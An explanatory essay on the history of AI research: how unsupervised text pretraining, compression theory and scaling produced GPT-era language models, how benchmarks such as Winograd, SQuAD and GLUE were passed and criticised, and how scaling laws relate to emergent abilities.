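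The method worked only on text similar to product reviews. On a large set of Yelp reviews, which discuss hospitality and atmosphere, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew 10,000-fold, and ended slightly below that of a simple program that counted phrases. The network also did badly at judging whether two image captions had similar meanings. Radford and colleagues thought that captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" were too unlike product reviews.

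### From GPT to GPT-3

Over the next three years, OpenAI and Google applied much the same approach to more varied text with Transformers.

| Model | Unlabelled text | Weights | Result on labelled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (April 2017) | 38 billion bytes of product reviews | about 80 million | 91.8% on film-review sentences (previous record 90.2%) |
| GPT (June 2018) | about 7,000 unpublished books | 117 million | Records on 9 of 12 tasks |
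| BERT (October 2018) | 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia | 340 million | 80.5 on GLUE, a set of language tasks (GPT scored 72.8) |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 8 million web pages | 1.5 billion | 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage, with no labelled training |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | 175 billion | 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder set, from 32 examples per task (fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0) |

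The paper that introduced GPT includes the comparison needed for Sutskever's test. The model averaged 74.7 on a set of labelled tasks after pretraining and fine-tuning, while the same network trained only on the labelled examples averaged 59.9. This gap of almost 15 points across several different tasks was much stronger evidence than a record score on film reviews.

Google used a slightly different objective for BERT, hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and training the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. This worked well for tasks such as classification, but made BERT less suited than GPT to writing text from beginning to end.

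OpenAI began to leave out the supervised stage with GPT-2. Given a passage and a conversation about it, the model answered questions by continuing the text. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples. It was much worse at summarising news articles, barely beating a method that picked three sentences at random. GPT-3 could take on a new task after reading a few worked examples in its input, without any change to its weights. On the SuperGLUE benchmark, it was far behind the best fine-tuned systems, which scored about 89.

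GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but had almost the same design. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written soon after GPT-3's release, describes that design as obsolete and the training method as the simplest possible. The essay's author had expected the benefits of size to start fading at around 100 billion weights, and was surprised that they did not.

In his test, Sutskever assumed that a supervised task would follow the unsupervised stage. GPT-3 often did not need one, because its training text already contained implicit examples of many tasks. On the web, answers follow questions and translations follow originals, so a model that predicts the next word gets practice at answering and translating. Memisevic had made a related point in 2016, that a child may hear "this is a dog" only a handful of times but receives an "ocean" of other labels, such as seeing that a dropped object breaks.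 On this view, the richness of the task matters more than whether the learning is supervised or unsupervised, and predicting the next word turned out to be a very rich task.

### Why prediction is compression

These results showed that predicting text helps with other tasks, but not why. The most developed explanation starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in

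code length = −log₂ p

bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 costs six. To explain loss, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose two models read the first word and then predict the rest with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Weaker model | Bits | Stronger model | Bits |
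|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| like | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/64 | 6 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | | 8 |

A method called arithmetic coding gets very close to these lengths. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next words, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the slice for "really", divides that slice in the same way for the following word, and so on. With the weaker model, the final slice is 1/16 × 1/4 × 1/64 = 1/4,096 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 12 binary digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the words.

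The loss that developers report is this code length per word, converted from bits to nats. Twelve bits over three words is four bits per word, and multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives a loss of 2.77. The stronger model's loss is 1.85.

The network with the sentiment neuron reached 1.12 bits per byte, compared with eight for uncompressed text. At that rate, its 38 billion bytes of reviews would shrink to about 5.3 billion. Decompressing them would also require the network itself, which adds roughly 0.3 billion bytes if each weight takes four bytes. Unlike loss per token, bits per byte does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, who suggested it for that reason as a way to compare different companies' models.

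A model can shorten the code only by finding regularities in the text. A model that tracks whether a reviewer is pleased can give "recommend" a higher probability in a happy review and "refund" a higher probability in an angry one. *The Scaling Hypothesis* applies the same reasoning to arithmetic. A small model, or one early in training, does best by memorising common sums. But the web contains too many sums to memorise, so a model with enough data and capacity predicts them more efficiently if it learns to add.

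Sutskever turned this idea into an answer to his own question of 2015 in a lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. Let X be a large body of unlabelled data and Y the data for the task one cares about. Write C for the length of the shortest code an ideal compressor can find. If the compressor works on both together, it can use any pattern that they share, so

saving = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

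measures how much the unlabelled data can help. Suppose X alone takes 1,000,000 bits, Y alone takes 10,000 and the two together take 1,004,000. Once the compressor has X, Y costs only another 4,000 bits instead of 10,000. If X and Y have nothing in common, the saving is about zero.

On this account, unsupervised learning should compress the unlabelled data as well as possible, because an ideal compressor misses nothing in X that could help with Y. The account also fits the sentiment neuron's failures, since product reviews share few patterns with image captions. No computer can run the ideal compressor, which would have to find the shortest program that reproduces the data. Sutskever proposed that a large neural network is a practical approximation, because training searches among the many programs that its weights can represent. A larger network can represent more programs, so it should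 come closer to the ideal.

The theory is weaker than the one Sutskever had for supervised learning. According to the theory, a perfect compressor would waste no useful information, but it does not predict how much a given network will gain on a given task. Sutskever acknowledged that it also does not explain why a simple classifier can so easily extract the useful information from a network, as one did with sentiment. He presented the theory three years after GPT-3, when the practical question had largely been answered.

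AI companies have nevertheless adopted the idea as a way to describe their work. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then drawing out its abilities by other means. Pachocki concedes that how well a model compresses data does not directly correspond to any task people care about. Sutskever described the same gap in 2015, and it remains, but developers now have years of evidence that improving compression also improves performance on such tasks.

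### How much was a new algorithm and how much was scale

The training objective, predicting the next word, dated back at least to Bengio's network of 2000. Some researchers also expected size to matter. In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton discussed the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", in which a reader needs common sense to know that "it" means the suitcase. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that neural networks could not handle this well yet, but would "when they are big enough to hold a lot of real-world knowledge". In the same article, Michael Witbrock, a research manager at IBM, attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's progress to computing power, 20% to larger datasets and 10% to better algorithms, but thought that algorithms had now become the main driver.

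Witbrock's view fits the first step, from the sentiment neuron to GPT, fairly well. GPT had only about 40% more weights than the sentiment neuron's model, and its books contained roughly 5 billion bytes of text, far less than the Amazon reviews. It did better because the text was more varied, because its developers fine-tuned the whole network and because it was a Transformer. An LSTM with the same pretraining, also tested in the GPT paper, averaged 69.1, compared with GPT's 74.7. At this size, the new architecture added 5.6 points, and pretraining with the old objective added almost 15.

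The method changed little from GPT to GPT-3, but the number of weights grew 1,500-fold. By the usual approximation of 6 × weights × tokens, training the sentiment neuron model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training GPT-3 three years later took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 16,000 times as much.

Developers could not have gone so far so soon without the Transformer. Extending the MIT team's scaling curves to the size of GPT-3 implies that an LSTM would have needed very roughly 1,000 times as much compute to reach the same loss, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extrapolation is long and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it suggests that the Transformer brought this result forward by several years and that an LSTM could in principle have reached it with enough compute.

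The third premise is therefore mostly wrong for learning from text. The solution combined an old objective, much more compute and data, and one major new algorithm, which Google researchers had designed for translation. Memisevic guessed that the problem might disappear as networks took on richer tasks, which is close to what happened.

Even so, a forecaster in 2015 could not have predicted the date from hardware trends alone. The forecaster would first have had to know that next-word prediction was the method to scale up, and the people who later scaled it up could not yet say what they wanted from unsupervised learning. The missing insight was largely that an existing method would keep improving.

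### Learning from less data, and from video

Text pretraining did not solve the other problem Sutskever raised with Beyer in 2015, how to do more with less data. He called it "the huge open problem" and thought progress on unsupervised learning would help. Pretraining did help in one sense, because a pretrained model can learn a new task from a few labelled examples. But models were trained on far more data in total. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, while GPT-3 was trained on more than 2,000 times as many.

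Sutskever returned to the subject in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a 15-year-old knows far less than a language model, but knows it more deeply and does not make the same mistakes. Evolution might explain part of the difference, because animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with much of what those skills require. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming in the same way, yet people learn these from little data too. He concluded that people may "just have better machine learning, period".

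If he is right, a much more efficient method exists that researchers have not yet found, or at least not published. He said he had ideas about it but couldn't discuss them freely. He also allowed for another explanation, that neurons do more computation than researchers think. Human learning would then be harder to copy, because it would depend partly on computing power that machines still lack.

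Video is difficult for a different reason. Nobody can list every possible next frame, so a network can't assign a probability to each one, as a language model does with its finite list of tokens. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that has to predict a single frame with the smallest average error will draw a faint ball on both sides, which is one source of the blur Bengio described. In their Turing lecture, Bengio and colleagues said that representing the range of plausible continuations was "essentially an unsolved problem".

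Researchers avoided this problem for still images with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph and different outputs for crops of different photographs. The network doesn't have to generate images. A simple classifier trained on its outputs did very well on standard recognition tests. Contrastive learning thus came much closer than GANs to passing Sutskever's test for images, but Bengio's test could not be applied to it because it cannot generate pictures.

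Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora now produce realistic clips, unlike the blurry cars of 2016. In 2025, Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video to predict an internal summary of missing parts rather than their pixels. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen before. This is the kind of benefit Sutskever had asked for. But much of the common sense that LeCun expected machines to learn by watching came from text instead. Current language models can easily infer that Jean, who picked up his phone and left the room, went out by the door.

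### Research ideas or more scale

Sutskever's view of what should come next has changed more than once. In December 2024 he told NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that pretraining as researchers knew it would end because the supply of internet text had stopped growing, according to a discussion of the talk in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. Other signs of trouble appeared that month. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs.

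In the 2025 interview, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that more data and compute would give a better model, whereas nobody can promise that researchers will have a good idea. But he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

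Figures published since then support him on the period just before the interview. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, comes after pretraining and does not change the pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so the largest gains of those years came from a new kind of training rather than from better compression.

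In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses OpenAI reported for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Starting from a loss of 0.9, the first rate would shorten the code for a given text by about 2% in a year and the second by about 17%.

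The size of the change is less certain than it appears, because all the figures come from one fairly small set of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. But it did so well before 2026, so the new method can't explain the recent acceleration.

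The acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining was running out. It fits better with Sutskever's claim that research matters again, because OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to long-term investments in both research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the two. According to IT之家, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025, so at least one leading developer improved its models without record-sized training runs.

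Sutskever's remark about a hundredfold increase will take longer to check. A hundred times Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice the rough guess quoted earlier for the largest training run of 2028.

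## Language understanding: a problem judged by tests that kept falling

Researchers found it easier to say what they wanted from language understanding than from unsupervised learning. A machine that understands a text should be able to answer questions about it, and any reader can check the answers. It was harder to find questions that a machine could not answer without understanding the text. In the 2010s researchers wrote several large sets of questions meant to require understanding. Machines soon scored about as well as people on most of them, and some of the tests' designers decided that the tests had measured the wrong thing.

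### What machines could not do around 2015

Word vectors had given networks a usable representation of single words, but Bengio told IBM that representing the meaning of a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph was still an open problem. He expected that within five years systems would be able to understand and generate language well, but thought that unsupervised learning would take longer. He also told Beyer that dialogue and reasoning were goals. He hoped that networks with a memory, which could store facts and work through a sequence of steps, would help with both.

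Dialogue systems of the time could not keep track of what they had said. Google researchers had trained one on a large collection of conversations. When asked what its job was, it said it was a lawyer, and when then asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) used this example to show that a machine could produce sensible sentences one at a time without following the wider context.

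Machines also struggled to work out what a pronoun refers to when the grammar leaves it open, as in the trophy and suitcase sentence that Hinton discussed in 2017. They could not reliably judge whether one sentence follows from another, either. Researchers had held annual contests on this task, called textual entailment, since the mid-2000s.

### Turning the problems into tests

The best-known test of machine understanding was the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and has to decide whether the other party is a person. Chatbots had used tricks to win contests based on it. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge because he wanted a test that was easier to mark and harder to cheat. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern,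 had helped to develop the challenge.

Each item comes from a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as picking the nearer noun gets about half right. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a machine could solve by word association. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

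Such sentences are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the collection himself, at about three pairs an hour, and the standard version contains only 273 sentences.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) was much larger. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a piece of the passage. For example, one passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Answers are scored by exact match, which gives credit only for the same words a person chose, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the expected answer is "property damage" and the machine answers "damage", it gets zero on exact match and 67% on F1.

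LAMBADA tests whether a machine can use context from several sentences back. The machine reads a passage from a novel and guesses the last word. In one passage, Julia tells a man that he only has to click the shutter. In the final sentence, he throws his cigarette away and takes the ____. The missing word is "camera". Paperno and colleagues kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole text and nobody in a group of ten guessed it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met both conditions.

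*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks into a single score to reward systems that could do more than one thing. One of the tasks is textual entailment. For example, a system is given a news item reporting that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and must determine whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The right answer is no, because the text does not mention an accident, even though he did have one.

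GLUE remained a challenging test for little more than a year. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with eight harder tasks. In one, the machine reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass. Dialogue never had a test as widely accepted as these, partly because no program could score free conversation the way a human judge would.

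| Test | Proposed | Human score | First machine score | When machines passed the human score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2010 | 92.1% | 57.1% in 2018 (the first above chance on the full set) | Just short, with 90.1% in November 2019 | RoBERTa, a pretrained Transformer, fine-tuned on some 40,000 similar sentences |
| SQuAD | 2016 | 82.3% exact match, 91.2% F1 | 51.0% F1 | January 2018 (exact match), September 2018 (F1) | Neural networks from Alibaba and Microsoft, followed by BERT in October 2018 |
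| LAMBADA | 2016 | None published with the test; OpenAI later put it above 95% | 0.1% | Still short in May 2020, with 86% | GPT-3, without fine-tuning |
| GLUE | 2018 | 87.1 | 70.0 | By early July 2019 | XLNet, a pretrained Transformer |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 89.8 | 71.5 | January 2021 | Larger pretrained Transformers from Microsoft and Google |

The first score on LAMBADA was low partly because of how Paperno and colleagues chose the passages. Before showing any to people, they removed every passage whose last word a simple language model assigned more than a very small probability. On ordinary passages from the same novels, their best model correctly predicted the last word 21.9% of the time.

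### What it took to pass them

Early Winograd programs relied on explicit knowledge. They broke each sentence into its grammatical parts, looked up relevant facts in a database or on the web, and applied rules of logic. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2019 program that solved 84.2% of the sentences when a person did the first two steps by hand. When software did the first step, the program solved fewer than half. The logic worked, but nobody could automatically supply it with the right facts.

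Pretrained language models avoided this problem because they had picked up much of the knowledge while learning to predict text. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd sentences in February 2019 without being trained to resolve pronouns, and GPT-3 scored 88.3% a year later.

The test designers often misjudged what a system would need to do well on their tests. Paperno and colleagues had a "hunch" that a longer-term memory, combined with some kind of reasoning about its contents, would be crucial for LAMBADA. GPT-2, a Transformer with no separate memory of that kind, reached 63% by predicting the next word.

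In late May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman 2019) described tasks with few training examples and no simple cues, such as GLUE's version of the Winograd challenge, as a serious blind spot for neural networks. The leading system scored 65.1% on that version, the same as a program that always gave the more common answer. In June another system scored 89.0%. Part of the improvement came from changing the form of the question. GLUE had turned each item into an entailment problem, such as deciding whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the original sentence. Kocijan had found that models did much better when they chose between the two nouns, as in the original challenge. Researchers also added training examples, and neither change required a new kind of network.

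The third premise is therefore mostly wrong for language too. When Wang and colleagues introduced SuperGLUE, they attributed the progress on GLUE to larger models, more compute, more data and better network designs. The Transformer was the most important of those designs. Bengio and colleagues also credited Transformers, pretrained to predict missing words, with revolutionising the field. Researchers had treated pronouns, entailment and long-range context as separate problems, but one general method led to rapid progress on all of them. Bengio's forecast to IBM had the two problems in the wrong order, since unsupervised learning on text made the progress in language possible.

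### Whether passing shows understanding

Sceptics point out that a machine can often get the right answer for the wrong reason. Online workers who write test questions leave patterns in them. If they tend to use "not" when writing a sentence that contradicts another, a machine can spot contradictions from that sentence alone. Wang and colleagues knew of this problem when they built GLUE, so they added a set of sentence pairs written by experts and checked that it contained no such giveaways. One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence implies the first, but not vice versa.

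By July 2019, the best systems had passed the overall human score on GLUE. They scored 0.42 on the expert pairs, where people score 0.80 and guessing scores about zero. At least at that time, a system could score well overall and still handle negation and logic poorly.

The Winograd sentences contained shortcuts as well. According to Kocijan and colleagues, other researchers found that 37 of the 273 could be solved by association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, but people speak of repairing roofs far more often than trees. Scores dropped considerably when another group corrected for loose scoring, leftover patterns in the data and the chance that models had seen the answers in training. Models that chose the right noun were also often unable to pick the correct explanation for their choice.

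Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and bring no progress on understanding. Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

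Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accept that the critics were right. The designers had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any test made of many small questions of one type can measure common sense. GLUE, a collection of English tasks, attracted a similar criticism. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how it came to serve as a general marker of progress in the field, partly because its designers had presented it as a measure of general language understanding.

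Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, raised a more fundamental objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given, because the text contains only the expressions.

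They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It can keep up small talk for a long time. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and does not know what the words refer to.

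Defenders of the tests have good answers to the argument from shortcuts. A model that relies on shortcuts learned from a test's training examples should fail without those examples. GPT-3 was given none for the Winograd sentences and came within four percentage points of the human score. That evidence is weakened by the fact that the sentences had been on the web for years, so GPT-3 may have read some of them. GPT-3 also beat a fine-tuned BERT on SuperGLUE, and that result is harder to explain by earlier exposure because the organisers kept the test answers private.

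Researchers also wrote new tests designed to block known shortcuts, but systems soon matched or approached human scores on these too. In 2018 the SQuAD team added more than 50,000 questions that look reasonable but have no answer in the passage, so a system has to recognise when not to answer. The best system that May scored 66.3% F1. Ten months later, on 20 March 2019, another system passed the human score of 89.5%, according to Stanford University's public leaderboard. On WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 Winograd-style sentences filtered to remove giveaways, machine scores rose from 79.1% to 91.3% in about a year and a half, while people score 94%. Kocijan and colleagues object that many of its sentences are badly written or still solvable by association.

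Bender and Koller's argument is harder to test. It concerns models trained on text alone, but many current models also learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers and from the results of running programs. The bear is no longer a good example, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks and can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the model is only recombining the words of people who did understand. That may be true, but then no answer the model gives could show that it understands, and the disagreement is about how to define understanding. People can find out whether a model can deal with customers' letters without settling that question.

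### Language and reasoning in 2026

Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might involve reading a long document and answering questions about it freely, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Current models routinely do both, and can, for example, write and repair software from a description in ordinary English. The shortcuts that sceptics found in the tests of 2019 cannot explain abilities this broad.

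Developers now mostly report results on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning. One of the best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. On a refined version with 1,000 questions, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

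As with LAMBADA, scores started low partly by design, because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The remaining errors are also weak evidence about language understanding, since a model that gets an organic chemistry question wrong has usually understood the question. By 2026, test designers could assume that models handled most of the language problems researchers had listed as unsolved in 2015.

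### The date depends on the test

Even a single test can give several dates for when computers overtook people. *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*, an article carried by Fortune on 15 January 2018, based its claim on Alibaba's exact-match score on SQuAD, 82.44 against 82.304 for people. Exact match lowers people's scores because they often choose a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the expected one. By F1, people stayed ahead for another eight months.

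The human score on SQuAD was also uncertain. Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported 86.8% F1, and the leaderboard later listed 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, measured it differently and reported 80.7%. By then, five months after SQuAD appeared, the best published system had reached 77.8%, about three points below the *NewsQA* estimate.

Nangia and Bowman called their human score for GLUE conservative. They gave online workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, whereas the machines had trained on as many as 393,000. On one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, the workers did much worse than the machines, probably because the instructions did not match how the original labellers had worked. When Nangia and Bowman counted only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose from 87.1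 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5. A company that used the higher human score would have concluded in 2019 that machines were still some way behind people.

The usual human score cited for the Winograd challenge is 92.1%, but one study reported a human score of 86.5% on the full set without describing its method. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, between the two. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls that result human-like and the test defeated, which is also the prevailing view.

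Early scores did not predict these dates well. SQuAD's best F1 rose from 51.0% to 77.8% in about five months of 2016. A straight line through those scores would have passed the human score of 91.2% around February 2017, about 19 months too early. Winograd scores stayed close to chance from 2011 to 2016, so a straight line would have given no date, yet machines came close to the human score within three years. The Winograd challenge probably lasted longest partly because it had no training set. Once researchers had collected tens of thousands of similar sentences, RoBERTa could learn from them.

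A forecaster in 2015 would have had to define language understanding before predicting when it would arrive. It arrived in January 2018 if judged by exact match on SQuAD, and three years later if judged by SuperGLUE. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues thought in 2022 that common sense was one of the major unsolved problems in AI, and a model trained only on text will never understand language under Bender and Koller's definition. Bengio's forecast of five years looks accurate by the first two standards and wrong by the others.

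## Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Tests of language understanding became too easy for the best models within a few years, so forecasters could not follow any one test for long. Loss does not become obsolete in the same way. Developers can compute it for any language model, and since about 2020 they have often been able to predict it before training starts. They have had much less success predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

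### Forecasting the loss of a large run

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell along a regular curve as they added training data. Better network designs lowered the curve but did not seem to make it steeper. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves for model size and compute, some of which held over a more than ten-millionfold range. In their fit, ten times more compute cut the loss by about 11%.

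The Chinchilla work at DeepMind in 2022 produced a formula with numbers in it. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about the same compute, but had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. That looks like a trivial difference, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Nobody could have calculated the seven points from the formula.

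OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, researchers fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted its final loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results. The prediction was accurate. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of the small models took no more than 2 × 10²¹. A developer could therefore estimate the final loss of a run costing tens of millions of dollars by first spending a tiny fraction of that on small models.

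Such a forecast assumes that the large run will use the same design and data as the small ones, so it cannot include the effect of an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic with three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

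Flat results before such a jump can mislead researchers into thinking that a new algorithm is necessary. In a task called Word in Context, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers had suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then did better than chance with the same general design.

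Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the answer earns a point only if all ten are right. Let the loss on each step follow a smooth scaling law, halving with every hundredfold increase in compute. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the loss per step is −ln p, and the chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰, assuming that mistakes are independent and the model never corrects one. With invented starting values:

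| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per step | Each step right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10²² | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 such problems, the first model would almost certainly get none right and the second about two. Those two scores alone would give little reason to expect 37 from the fourth model. But the accuracy of each step improves steadily from the start, and someone who recorded it could predict the later scores quite well.

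Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires exactly the right string of characters, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. They also produced artificial "emergence" in simple image networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

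Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022, noting that models often assign more probability to the right answer well before their scores start to rise. But a strict marking rule is sometimes the one that matters. A customer who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit, even if most of the digits are right. For that customer the ability does arrive suddenly, even if a researcher with access to the probabilities could have predicted it.

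Some jumps in ability remain when the marking rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and compared them by loss instead of compute. On tasks such as MMLU and school mathematics problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below about 2.2 and then improved, even under marking rules that give partial credit. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, which supports the idea that loss tracks ability. However, the researchers had to find the threshold by experiment.

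The two sides disagree less about what happens than about whether researchers could always predict it with a good enough measurement. Partial credit makes an ability easier to predict only after someone has identified the task, written the problems and decided what counts as partly right.

### How well anyone can forecast a test score

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI researchers tried to predict both its loss and how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They based the HumanEval predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. They used the negative logarithm of the success rate, which turns the last column of the table above into roughly 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a pattern as regular as the loss. This only works if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, so the researchers left out the 15 hardest problems.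 They grouped the rest by difficulty, and their predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

The same report gives a counterexample, a task called hindsight neglect. The model reads about a bet, including the odds and how it turned out, and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged by the outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got almost every question right.

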